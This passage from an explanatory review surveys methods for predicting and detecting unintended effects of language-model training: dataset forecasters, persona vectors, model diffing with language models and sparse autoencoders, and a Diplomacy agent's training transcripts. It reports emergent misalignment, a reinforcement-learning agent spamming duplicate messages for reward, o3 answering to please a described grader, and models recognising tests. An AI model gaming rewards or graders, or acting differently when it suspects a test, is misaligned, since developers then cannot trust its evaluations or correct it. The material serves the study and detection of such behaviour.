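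For each combination of model, dataset and misbehaviour, forecasters gave a probability that the misbehaviour would emerge. The final test used the five most capable models, with datasets that had no role in developing the forecasters. The misbehaviour emerged in about 22% of these cases. The scores below are AUROC values. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case in which the misbehaviour emerged than to a random case in which it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

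| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model about to be trained, forecasting its own behaviour | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the general-purpose models | 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals below | 0.79 |
| A formula combining the four signals | 0.80 |

The formula is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

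p = σ(w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b)

σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the weights w come from the outcomes for the 12 less capable models. α is how often this kind of misbehaviour emerged in earlier training runs, and b is how often the model already chose the bad answers before fine-tuning. The other two signals, γ and B, come from reading the data. One language model searches the dataset and writes a short report on anything in it that might corrupt a model. A second model then scores how coherently the data pushes towards the misbehaviour in question, and this score is γ. B is the highest such score for any of the 16 misbehaviours and measures how bad the data is in general.

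The fitted formula relies almost entirely on B. It separates harmful datasets from harmless ones but gets little information from the data about which misbehaviour will follow. Its probabilities are fairly accurate, with an average squared difference between forecast and outcome of 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always forecasting 22%. Given the same four signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well, but its probabilities were much less accurate, with an average squared difference of 0.206.

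Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide which examples to delete from UltraChat, a real set of training conversations. On the multiple-choice questions, models trained on the remaining data misbehaved less than models trained on all of it. Results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the difference between filtering and not filtering was within the margin of error. The forecasts may therefore predict multiple-choice answers better than they predict behaviour in open conversation. All the experiments used supervised fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples, far fewer than a company would use to train a product.

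### Reading the data through the model

Someone who reads only the training text has to guess how it will affect a particular model. Several methods therefore run text through the model before training and examine the model's activations.

One such method uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. To find the vector for a trait, a researcher collects answers that show the trait and answers that show its opposite, and subtracts the average activations:

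v = mean activation(answers with the trait) − mean activation(answers with its opposite)

Each layer of the network gives a candidate direction. The researcher keeps the one that changes the model's behaviour most when added to its activations, and can then screen training data for examples that lie in that direction.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization With Value Representations*, used these vectors to predict how training on one value affects others. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They trained separate copies of four base models on one value at a time, for 49 of the values, and measured how the training changed each model's support for all 66. Suppose a model favours a value with an average score of a before training and a′ afterwards, over many dilemmas in which the value conflicts with another.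 The effect of the training is then

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and (a′ − a) / a otherwise.

If training on patience raises a model's honesty score from 0.6 to 0.8, it closes half of the gap between 0.6 and 1, so G is 0.5. If the score instead drops to zero, G is −1.

Liu and colleagues then asked whether training on one value had more effect on values with similar vectors. The rank correlation between similarity and effect was 0.45 for the best methods based on activations, compared with 0.05 for the similarity of the values' written descriptions. The best possible score for any symmetric measure of similarity was about 0.89. The descriptions, measured this way, were therefore almost no help in predicting whether training on one value would strengthen another. But the measure was crude. A program turned each description into a list of numbers and compared the lists, which is not the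 same as having a person or a strong language model think about the descriptions. The same program did substantially better when it compared examples of behaviour, though not as well as the activations. So part of the activations' advantage over the descriptions came from using examples, which doesn't require looking inside the model.

Persona vectors only cover traits that somebody has thought of. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, look for whatever separates the good answers from the bad ones in preference data, where each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected answer. Their reasoning starts from a standard result about training that maximises a reward r while keeping the policy close to the original policy π₀:

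π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The best policy under this objective makes each answer y to a prompt x more likely the higher its reward r, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the original. If chosen answers tend to contain links, r is higher for answers with links, and the policy will produce more such answers. This holds even if the people who compared the answers never cared about links.

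To find such features, Bhalla and colleagues run both answers through the model and split the activations with a sparse autoencoder. They group features that tend to be active together, and they group the preference pairs by what the two answers are about. For each group of pairs and each group of features, they calculate

Δ = (average of u inside the group of pairs) − (average of u outside it),

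where u is positive when the features appear more in the chosen answer than in the rejected one. Subtracting the average outside the group removes differences that run through the whole dataset, such as chosen answers being longer. A language model then labels the groups in words, and a person can open the examples behind each label.

They tested the method by training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. The predicted changes in features accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes (an R² of 0.9). A second version of the method, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, reached an R² of 0.58, perhaps partly because many of these kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data.

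An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but it only shows that the model moved towards the chosen answers on familiar prompts from Dolci itself. It doesn't show that the method could predict how training on outdated bird names would affect a conversation about telephones. The R² also compares only numbers, so it doesn't test whether the labels are right. Bhalla and colleagues checked the labels separately by reading examples and measuring some of the predicted behaviours directly.

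*Predictive Data Debugging*, an account of the same work by Goodfire, the interpretability company that did it, describes several of these behaviours. Some pairs in the dataset presented a harmful request as part of a story, and the chosen answer went along with it. After training, the model was more likely to comply with harmful requests. It also gave many more links in answers on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented. Its results on a general test of sycophancy hardly changed, but it had begun to praise users who sent it nonsense about physics. Ai2 (2026), the institute whose open data and training methods Goodfire used, accepts that training can improve a model overall while weakening a safeguard in a particular context.

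To test the method on a case where they already knew the cause, the researchers altered some of the training data so that its answers mentioned goblins. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half its answers, and the method traced this to the altered examples. Changes to the data or the training then removed the mentions of goblins, but similar changes only partly removed the invented links and the praise for bad physics.

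Goodfire argues that this method measures what training will do, whereas having a language model read the data yields a guess. The method requires access to the model's activations, so Chen and colleagues could not have used such a method on GPT-4.1 or other models that outsiders can reach only through a company's servers.

### Two explanations of emergent misalignment

A theory of why side effects happen would help a reader know what to look for. According to Anthropic's persona selection model, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and later training selects among them. A helpful programmer rarely puts security holes in a customer's code without a warning, so training on such code favours a malicious character, who also gives malicious answers about other things. Similarly, training on the outdated bird names favours a nineteenth-century character, because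 the people who used those names lived then.

Some direct evidence supports this account. Qureshi reports that when OpenAI repeated the insecure-code experiment, the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". The account also implies that text about AI in the pretraining data should affect which character a model becomes. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about misaligned AI raised it. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

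Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject talk of an evil persona. In their view, emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, which affects a prompt more strongly the more it resembles the training data. They fine-tuned several models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Before the training, they had measured how far each of 822 test prompts x was from the data:

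d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ)

Here h(x) is the original model's activation for the prompt, μ is the average activation for the training prompts, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. GPT-5.4 rated how evil the fine-tuned models' answers were. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers, and the rank correlation between distance and rating averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Both choices make the correlation stronger, but the pattern appears in many layers and was almost absent in the models before fine-tuning.

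They then instructed the original models to act evil and looked for the same pattern. The average correlation was only −0.08, so they conclude that fine-tuning does something different from switching to an evil persona. But the correlation varied widely between models, from +0.69 for Google's Gemma 3 to −0.66 for OLMo 3.1, and a fine-tuned OLMo 3.1 scored almost the same, −0.65. The experiment is evidence against a persona that is equally evil on every prompt, but it is compatible with one that some prompts bring out more than others.

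Two of their other experiments are harder to explain with a single evil character. Training on bad advice rewritten as code, with the same content, produced much less misalignment than training on the original advice. On average, their changes of format reduced misalignment by about half. They also looked for a direction in the activations that corresponds to misalignment. In a model trained on bad medical advice, 4.5% of test answers were misaligned. Removing that model's own misalignment direction lowered the figure to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

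*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment mostly increases steadily as the model fits its training data more closely, whatever the learning schedule. This pattern is consistent with both ordinary generalisation and a gradual change of character.

The two accounts help predict different aspects of side effects. Distance from the data indicates where misbehaviour will be strongest, once somebody knows that the data is harmful. Asking who would have written the data gives a hint that bird names will produce a nineteenth-century speaker, which distance does not. Distance also fails for small changes to a prompt. Adding a few random tokens to the end often made the answers much more or less evil, and distance did not predict which. Chen and colleagues' formula relies most on how bad the data is in general, a signal that comes from the idea of a broad persona. Ye and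 colleagues suggest testing both accounts on their collection.

### When training changes less than expected

Reading the data can also lead people to expect too much. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on thousands of conversations in which an assistant admits its mistakes, then announces that it has made the chatbot honest. The chatbot may have learned only to admit mistakes in conversations like those.

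Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found an example of this in experiments on older Claude models (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026). One of their tests put a model into fictional dilemmas in which it could misbehave. Training on very similar dilemmas improved the score on that test but made no difference in separate audits, so the data's similarity to the test was a poor guide to how the model would behave elsewhere. Training the model to advise other people on ethical dilemmas, which looks less relevant, reduced misbehaviour on the test to almost nothing. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

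The content of training documents can be a poor guide to their effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on documents published by Tice and colleagues, between pretraining and the later stages. OpenAI trained one version on documents about aligned AI and another on documents about misaligned AI. In agentic tests, where a model carries out tasks instead of just chatting, neither version behaved measurably differently from a model trained without these documents. In chat tests, both were better aligned than that model, by similar amounts. Someone who had only read the documents would have expected the second version to be worse.

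## Comparing transcripts from before, during and after training

After training, developers can send the same messages to the old and new versions of a model and compare the replies, so they no longer have to forecast what it will do. For the railway's chatbot, one person could read a few dozen pairs of replies in an afternoon. An AI company may have thousands of replies, or records of an agent's work that are each as long as a short book, and needs a way to summarize them in a few sentences.

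### Describing the difference between two bodies of text

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, treated this as a search problem. Given two collections of text, D₀ and D₁, they look for a description s, such as "is about sport", that fits the texts in D₁ better than those in D₀. They score each description by its classification accuracy:

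CA(s) = P(x₁ fits s better than x₀),

where x₁ is a random text from D₁ and x₀ a random text from D₀. A perfect description scores 1, and one that has nothing to do with the difference scores about 0.5.

Their system used two language models. The first, GPT-3, read five texts from each collection and proposed a description, repeating this with different texts until there were 60 candidates. Five texts can be unrepresentative, so a second model checked every candidate on 400 random pairs, and the system kept the five that scored best. The researchers also fine-tuned both models on 302 descriptions with matching texts.

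They tested the system on 54 pairs of collections that people had already described, and graded the results without knowing which version of the system had produced them. A version succeeded on a pair if any of its five descriptions came close to a human one. A smaller GPT-3 without fine-tuning or a second model succeeded 7% of the time. Adding both raised this to 61%, and using the largest GPT-3 raised it to 76%.

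In one case the system's description was better than the one in common use. Many researchers had used a collection called SUBJ to test whether programs can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described its two halves as film reviews and plot summaries, which are the sources its makers had used. Describing the reviews as "subjective" would also have scored well, because reviews are full of opinions. Classification accuracy measures only how well a description separates two sets of text, and several descriptions may do that equally well.

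### Two answers to each of a thousand prompts

*VibeCheck* (2024) applied this idea to language models, looking for differences in style that reveal which model wrote an answer. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, built an improved version. It needs no access to either model's weights or activations, only the ability to send prompts and read the answers. It works as follows:

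1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts, taken from a collection of real conversations with chatbots called WildChat.
2. For each prompt, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the two answers and lists the differences, such as "Model A is more verbose".
3. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" become the same statement. It then groups statements with similar meanings into clusters.
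4. Gemini reads each cluster and writes one hypothesis about it, such as "Provides short and concise answers".
5. The program restores the names and counts how many of the differences in the cluster belong to each model. If one model accounts for at least 65%, the hypothesis is assigned to that model. Otherwise the program discards the cluster.
6. Gemini, now acting as a judge, checks the remaining hypotheses against the original answers and rejects those that point to the wrong model.

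Suppose the railway's two chatbots produce a cluster of 100 differences about offers of compensation. If 80 of them attribute the offers to the new chatbot, the program hypothesizes that the new chatbot offers compensation more often. If only 55 do, it forms no hypothesis. The 65% cut-off is the same for clusters of every size. In a cluster of ten, a split of seven to three would pass, but two identical models would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

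Kempf and colleagues therefore test the surviving hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For each one, the judge decides which answer fits the hypothesis better, or that neither does. The judge doesn't know which model the hypothesis favours. This yields two numbers:

frequency f = (prompts on which the judge picks either answer) / (all prompts)

accuracy a = (prompts on which it picks the predicted model) / (prompts on which it picks either answer)

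Earlier work combined the share of prompts on which a behaviour appears (f) and the share of those appearances that are in the predicted model (a) into a single score, equivalent to f(2a − 1). A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts, always in the predicted model, scores 0.1, as does one that appears on every prompt but in the predicted model only 55% of the time.

The combined score can also rank the most important finding low. One of the models studied was a small Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice until it became broadly misaligned. The pipeline hypothesized that this model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". That hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of 500 prompts), which gave it a combined score of 0.03. The hypothesis that the model's answers were shorter scored 0.73, with an accuracy of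 94% and a frequency of 83%.

### Language models compared with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can do the same job without a language model comparing every pair of answers. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) have a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, read both models' answers. The reader's activations go through an SAE with 65,536 features, most of which already have labels. A program calculates the share of each model's answers in which each feature is active. A language model then relabels the features whose shares differ most between the two models and summarises them as hypotheses. Since the activations come from the reader, the method works on text from any model.

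Jiang and colleagues used it to compare xAI's Grok-4 with nine other models. Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and invited the user to reply 46 points more often. When a riddle began with a carton of eggs and ended by asking about a basket, Grok-4 noted that the riddle hadn't mentioned a basket earlier and answered each possible reading. They also compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. Each generation discussed trade-offs more than the one before, and from GPT-4.1 onwards the models began ending their responses with offers of further help tailored to the question.

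In their tests, the SAE found larger differences than two methods that used only language models, which cost two to eight times as much. Kempf and colleagues found the two approaches more evenly matched when they compared their own pipeline with a modified version of the SAE method. The table covers three comparisons: the misaligned Qwen model and its original, a fine-tuned Gemma model and its original, and two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

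| Measure | Language models only | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new prompts | Similar, but 63% for the Gemini releases | Similar, but 72% for the Gemini releases |
| Frequency on new prompts | Similar | Similar |
| Interest to a researcher (1 to 5) | Low to moderate | Low to moderate, slightly higher for Qwen |
| Level of abstraction (1 to 5) | 3.8 to 4.3 | 2.4 to 3.5 |
| Share of hypotheses the judge accepted on the original answers | Usually higher | Usually lower |

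The descriptions differ most clearly in how abstract they are. When the newer Gemini release used more tables, the language models described it as using tables to organise information, while the SAE method described more frequent use of the pipe and hyphen characters that make up tables. Both were right, since a direct count found tables in 0.7% of the older release's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's. For the misaligned Qwen model, one SAE hypothesis was that it used more connecting words such as "as" and "or" in sentences encouraging harmful actions. A reader might take the finding to be the connecting words rather than the encouragement of harm.

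Each approach also found differences the other missed. Only the language models found that the Qwen model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68, and only the SAE explicitly identified the newer Gemini release's greater use of mathematical notation. Kempf and colleagues also looked for the tokens where the two Gemini releases' predictions differed most, which requires access to their probabilities. They mostly found differences in formatting, such as whether a formula starts with one dollar sign or two.

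### Checking that a difference is real

Any two samples of answers differ somehow, and a language model asked to find differences will usually report some. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) therefore test every hypothesis statistically. They group prompts by subject, and for each group a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes one hypothesis. Another language model then reads the hypothesis and a new answer, without being told which of the two models wrote the answer, and scores from 0 to 100 how well it matches each model's supposed behaviour. The hypothesis passes if these scores separate the two models better than chance. Because they test many hypotheses at once, they tighten the threshold so that only about 5% of the hypotheses that pass should be false alarms.

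One of their tests found a side effect that a standard test had missed. They had changed ten facts in a Llama 3 model by editing its weights directly. The standard test, which compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", showed almost no change in the model's attitudes. In longer answers, however, the edited model kept drifting towards politics in Belarus, Albania and the USSR. When it was asked to continue texts about entertainers, it often turned the entertainers into political figures. One of the edited facts concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the edits had apparently affected unrelated subjects.

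A hypothesis that passes has helped a model tell the two sets of answers apart, but parts of it may still be false. Pope and colleagues point out that their hypotheses tend to combine several differences, because a longer list gives the scoring model more information to use. If the edited model brings up Albania more often but is no ruder than before, a hypothesis that mentions both Albania and rudeness may still pass.

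### Following an agent through training

Reinforcement learning produces transcripts throughout training, so researchers can also see when a behaviour appears. The simplest method is to count how often it occurs. *LEGO-RL* (2026) compares 420 transcripts from the start of a coding agent's training with 420 from the end. The share in which the agent reread a file it had edited rose from 74% to 98%, and the average number of files it looked at before its first edit rose from 3.5 to 6.9. But it still reproduced the fault before trying to fix it only 11% of the time, up from 7%. A fixed program did the counting, so these figures don't depend on a language model's judgement, but someone had to choose the behaviours in advance.

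Counting what a model writes can also give a different result from counting what it does. *WebCoder* (2026) describes the training of an agent that builds web pages. During training, the agent wrote more about inspecting its work but did not use its inspection command more often. A language model summarising the transcripts could easily have reported that the agent had become more careful.

In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a language model compared 30 pairs of transcripts in which a coding agent attempted the same task before and after training. It preferred the transcript from after training in 25 pairs. Counts of the agent's actions helped to explain this preference, as the trained agent used its tools more and corrected itself more often.

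### Learning to play Diplomacy

In the most detailed study of this kind, *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen3-235B, a large open language model, as they trained it to play full-press Diplomacy, at a cost of about $30,000. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players control rival powers and compete for territory. In the full-press version, players also negotiate by sending messages, and they often form alliances and betray them.

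The agent earned 1 point for each supply centre (a territory that counts towards winning) it gained and lost 1 for each it lost. It earned another 0.2 for every centre above its starting number. To encourage negotiation, the reward included 0.02 for each message the agent sent while the players were planning their moves. The agent lost 0.05 for each message it sent at other times and 0.1 for each badly formed command.

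The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares games that start under the same conditions. In each group of K = 16 games, game i has an advantage

A_i = R_i − (1/K) Σ_j R_j,

which is its total reward minus the group's average. Training makes the agent's actions more likely in games with a positive advantage and less likely in games with a negative one. Suppose two games end with the same territory, but the agent sent 30 more messages in one of them. That game scores 0.6 higher, and training favours everything the agent did in it, whether or not the messages achieved anything.

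The agent improved in one of the two training runs but not in the other. Each run had 25 steps, with 8 groups of 16 games per step, so together they produced 6,400 game records. Each record was about 50,000 tokens long. Most of the analysis used a sample of 900 games from the successful run.

Yan and colleagues generated hypotheses from these records in two ways. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash shortened each game to about 10,000 tokens, then condensed 36 summaries from the same training step into one of similar length. This reduced each step's 1.8 million tokens of transcript by a factor of about 180. Claude Opus 4.5 then read the combined summaries in order and proposed 14 hypotheses about what had changed.

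The second method used an SAE with 262,000 features and Google's Gemma 3 27B as the reader. A program searched for features that became steadily more or less active in the agent's own text as training went on. A language model labelled these features and rated how interesting they were. Many features meant little by themselves, so the language model grouped similar ones into "meta-features". One meta-feature combined four features related to Napoleon and empire, and its activity rose during training.

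The summaries described strategy over whole games. The agent increasingly joined alliances against Germany, became more aggressive in its diplomacy and had less trouble with its commands. The features showed habits of expression that the summaries mostly left out. The agent began to write as an emperor with royal titles, issued ultimatums, proposed formal pacts, switched into other languages and interrupted its own reasoning with "Wait". Some of these habits probably helped in the game, but the royal titles had no obvious benefit.

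### Ratings and predictions

Yan and colleagues first asked three developers of the Diplomacy environment to rate 54 hypotheses without knowing where they came from. The developers marked whether each was helpful, meaning they would want to explore it further, and whether it was clear enough to apply to new examples.

The researchers then tested whether the hypotheses made the effects of training easier to recognise. They paired a 250-token excerpt from the first five training steps with one from the last five, and asked language models from three families which came earlier. The models answered once without the hypothesis and once with it. A hypothesis counted as useful if it made a statistically significant difference over 50 pairs.

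| Source of the hypotheses | Rated helpful | Rated clear | Useful to the language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Single SAE features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Grouped SAE features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 (90%) |

The experts rated the summaries' hypotheses most helpful, but few of those hypotheses helped the language models. They could still be true, because an excerpt of 250 tokens is only about half a percent of a game. An alliance against Germany may take many turns to become visible, while a royal title is visible at once.

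The choice of excerpts also made the test easier. If a hypothesis was that royal titles become more common, the later excerpt came from a passage that contained them, while the earlier one was random. A model that had read the hypothesis could pick the excerpt with the titles and be right, even if titles were equally common at the start of training. Yan and colleagues checked for this by choosing both excerpts at random. The average gain in accuracy fell from 8 to 7 percentage points for the features and stayed at 8.3 for the summaries, so the selection seems to have mattered little on average. But the summaries helped slightly more than the features in this check, so the gap between 21% and 90% may exaggerate how much better the features are.

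In a second study, 32 volunteers gave 277 answers to the same kind of question. Each saw up to five pairs of excerpts, first without a hypothesis and then with one. Without a hypothesis, they were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. The table shows some of the 18 hypotheses.

| What the volunteers were told about the agent during training | Source | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| It increasingly divides the map into "my territory" and "your domain" | Grouped features | 100% |
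| It turns against Germany | Summaries | 89% |
| It increasingly writes like an emperor | Grouped features | 83% |
| It proposes more formal non-aggression pacts | Grouped features | 33% |
| It becomes more deceptive | Summaries | 25% |
| It uses more foreign languages | Grouped features | 20% |
| It has less trouble with its commands | Summaries | 0% |

People scored 48% without help. Seven of the 12 hypotheses from grouped features raised that score, but only one of the six from summaries did. The other ten lowered it, one of them by only two points. Each percentage is based on only about eight answers, so some of the extreme values are probably luck.

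This was partly because the excerpts often didn't contain the behaviour. In several of the pairs for the hypothesis about foreign languages, both excerpts were entirely in English. That would leave people guessing, but it doesn't explain why they did worse than guessing. Some hypotheses may also have been awkward to use. All three that described something becoming rarer led to scores of 25% or less. Someone who is told that errors decline and sees an error in one excerpt has to choose the other excerpt as the later one, which is easy to get the wrong way round.

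The experts' ratings and the volunteers' scores measure different things. A developer may reasonably want to investigate a claim about growing deception, even if readers can't recognise it in a short excerpt. But the ratings do not show that a hypothesis is true, or that it helps readers recognise or predict the agent's behaviour better (predictive uplift).

### Duplicate messages and duplicate diary entries

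One of the features that grew more active late in the successful run marked duplicate messages. The agent was sending the same message repeatedly. Each copy sent at the right time earned 0.02 points, so fifty of them were worth as much as a supply centre. The developers had wanted the agent to negotiate, but it earned the reward even when a message contained nothing new.

While looking into this, Yan and colleagues noticed that the agent had also begun duplicating entries in its private diary, which earned no reward. They confirmed both trends by searching the transcripts for repeated text. Someone who had read only the reward rules could have predicted the duplicate messages, but not the duplicate diary entries. The habit of repetition might have spread from the message command to the similar diary command. The transcripts alone can't show whether the agent was in any sense aiming for reward.

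The features also helped to explain why the other run failed. In that run, the agent never learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game. The feature for this command began to differ between the two runs at step 6, while their rewards stayed close until step 9. A developer watching the feature could in principle have stopped the failing run three steps earlier. But the researchers found the feature after they knew how both runs had ended, and they had only one run of each kind. Someone watching a new run would not know which of thousands of features to watch.

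### What the gain from prompting shows

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the hypotheses would help an agent play. They added ten of them as advice, each with three example passages, to the prompt of a Qwen3 model that had not been trained on Diplomacy. The agent, playing France, averaged 43.65 points with the advice and 38.20 without it, a gain of 14.2%.

The statistical evidence for this gain is weaker than it looks. The paper describes ten games with the advice and ten without, and reports a t-statistic of 2.91 with p = 0.006. With the reported averages and standard deviations (8.06 with the advice, 2.24 without), ten games in each group would give a t-statistic of about 2.06, just short of significance at p = 0.05. The published t-statistic is consistent with twenty games in each group.

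If the gain is real, something in the added text helps a model play Diplomacy. We can't tell which of the ten hypotheses helped, because the agent received them all together, and the 30 example passages may have helped more than the hypotheses did. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with ordinary advice from a strategy guide, which might have worked just as well without describing anything the trained agent had learned.

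Advice can be useful without being faithful, like the highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined. "Build coalitions against a common threat" could improve an agent's play even if training had never taught the trained agent to do this. The sentence about duplicate diary entries, by contrast, is true, but nobody would expect it to help France. Testing whether the hypotheses describe the trained agent requires looking at its behaviour. The volunteers' test did this, and two of the ten hypotheses in the prompt, about formal pacts and reciprocal offers, had not helped the volunteers.

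### Behaviour that the prompts never trigger

The results of all these methods depend on the prompts or games that produced the transcripts. Pope and colleagues compared a Llama 2 model with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They tested 135 hypotheses on prompts about personality and values, and none passed. On prompts to complete factual texts, about ten out of 50 passed. The altered model left more blanks, gave vaguer answers and made more factual mistakes. These effects were mild, but an inspector using only the personality and values prompts would have reported no side effects.

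Kempf and colleagues had a similar problem with the fine-tuned Gemma model in their comparison. Other researchers had trained it, as a model organism, to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither the language models nor the SAE detected this. Both instead detected real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and more repetitive answers.

To find out why, they first confirmed that the model did make the assumption when someone asked it what to wear to a wedding. They then had a language model rate how likely each of their 1,000 prompts was to bring out an assumption about gender, and only 57 were suitable. They collected 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from each model. Fewer than 7% treated the user as a woman, and the fine-tuned model did so no more often than the original. The judge was also inconsistent. Two answers about packing for Morocco both recommended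 modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge counted only one of them as assuming a female user.

More prompts help with behaviour that is merely rare. If a behaviour appears on a share p of prompts, the chance that n random prompts all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a behaviour appears on average once in a thousand prompts, a sample of 1,000 prompts will miss it 37% of the time, and a sample of 5,000 will miss it less than 1% of the time. A method that looks for clusters of similar differences needs more than one appearance. If the behaviour depends on a trigger that ordinary users never type, like the code in Goel and colleagues' basketball organism, the chance of seeing it on any given prompt is practically zero, and a larger sample won't help.

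When training data is available, it can suggest better prompts. Jiang and colleagues used an SAE to look for features of prompts and answers that often occur together in Tülu 3's training data. Many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers then wrote new prompts with different combinations of features and found that the trained model used the phrase mainly when a problem had several parts and involved a named character. It sometimes used the phrase for coding problems too.

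An inspector who has only the two models must guess which questions to ask. To uncover the Gemma model's assumption with a question about wedding clothes, the inspector would first have to suspect that the model treats users as women. If the railway's staff tested their chatbot only with polite questions about the timetable, comparing the transcripts would not reveal that it gives refunds to angry passengers.

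## Telling which incentive a model has learned

The Diplomacy agent earned points by sending the same message repeatedly, but its transcripts could not show whether it was aiming for points or had picked up a habit. Even a complete and accurate description of what a model did in training may not show what the model is aiming at.

### Why good behaviour in training is ambiguous

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect a coin in a simple video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and when the researchers put the coin somewhere else, it often ignored the coin and ran to the end. Nobody could have distinguished this policy from one that looked for coins during training, because both would run right and get the coin.

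If two aims lead to the same actions in every training situation, they earn the same reward, and the training signal favours neither. Watching the model doesn't help either. Let A and B be two possible aims and b the behaviour in training. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | b) / P(B | b) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(b | A) / P(b | B)].

When both aims lead to b, the last fraction is 1, so observing b doesn't change the odds. An observer who thought "run right" three times as likely as "get the coin" should still think so after a million successful runs. The most direct new evidence comes from situations where the two aims lead to different actions.

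### Three aims for a ticket adviser

Suppose the railway trains another chatbot to tell passengers the cheapest valid ticket for a journey. The grader, a simple program, compares each answer with a price list and awards a point if they match. Throughout training, the price list is correct and the passengers want the correct answer. The chatbot might learn to do the task, to give whatever answer the grader rewards, or to give whatever answer the passenger wants.

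| Situation | If it does the task | If it pleases the grader | If it pleases the passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary question from training | Cheapest valid ticket | Cheapest valid ticket | Cheapest valid ticket |
| Fares have changed, but the grader still uses the old list | Cheapest ticket at today's fares | Cheapest ticket on the old list | Cheapest ticket at today's fares |
| A passenger wrongly insists that an off-peak ticket is valid at 8 am | Peak ticket | Peak ticket | Off-peak ticket |

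The old price list shows whether a chatbot has learned to do the task or to please the grader, and the mistaken passenger shows whether it has learned to do the task or to please the passenger. Either case also distinguishes a chatbot that pleases the grader from one that pleases the passenger. But the price-list test works only if the chatbot has learned that the grader's list is out of date. Otherwise, a chatbot that pleases the grader will quote today's fares, just as one that does the task would.

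The railway could add mistaken passengers to the training data, and the grader would then penalise a chatbot that gave in to them. This wouldn't work for the old price list, because the grader would reward the old fares and so strengthen the policy the railway wants to remove. If the railway corrected the list, the two aims would agree again. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make the same point about reward-seeking in general in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A policy that correctly anticipates its grader gets high reward, so training has nothing to penalise.

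### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One way to test for reward-seeking is to describe a grader in the prompt that rewards something other than what the model was asked to do. In one test, a late version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and gave an even number. However, models can recognise that they are being tested. GPT-5.5 concluded that a conflict between the grader and the user was a test, and it sided with the user. That might have been its real preference or only what it thought the testers wanted.

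Reading a model's written reasoning is also not enough to tell which incentive it has learned, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for misalignment, therefore changed the belief itself, using synthetic document finetuning. In this method, a language model writes articles, memos and textbook passages set in a world where some invented claim is true, and the researchers fine-tune the model under study on them. They used about 4,600 documents for each claim. The documents described what the grader or somebody else prefers but never showed an AI acting on that preference, because the model might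 then have imitated the behaviour it read about.

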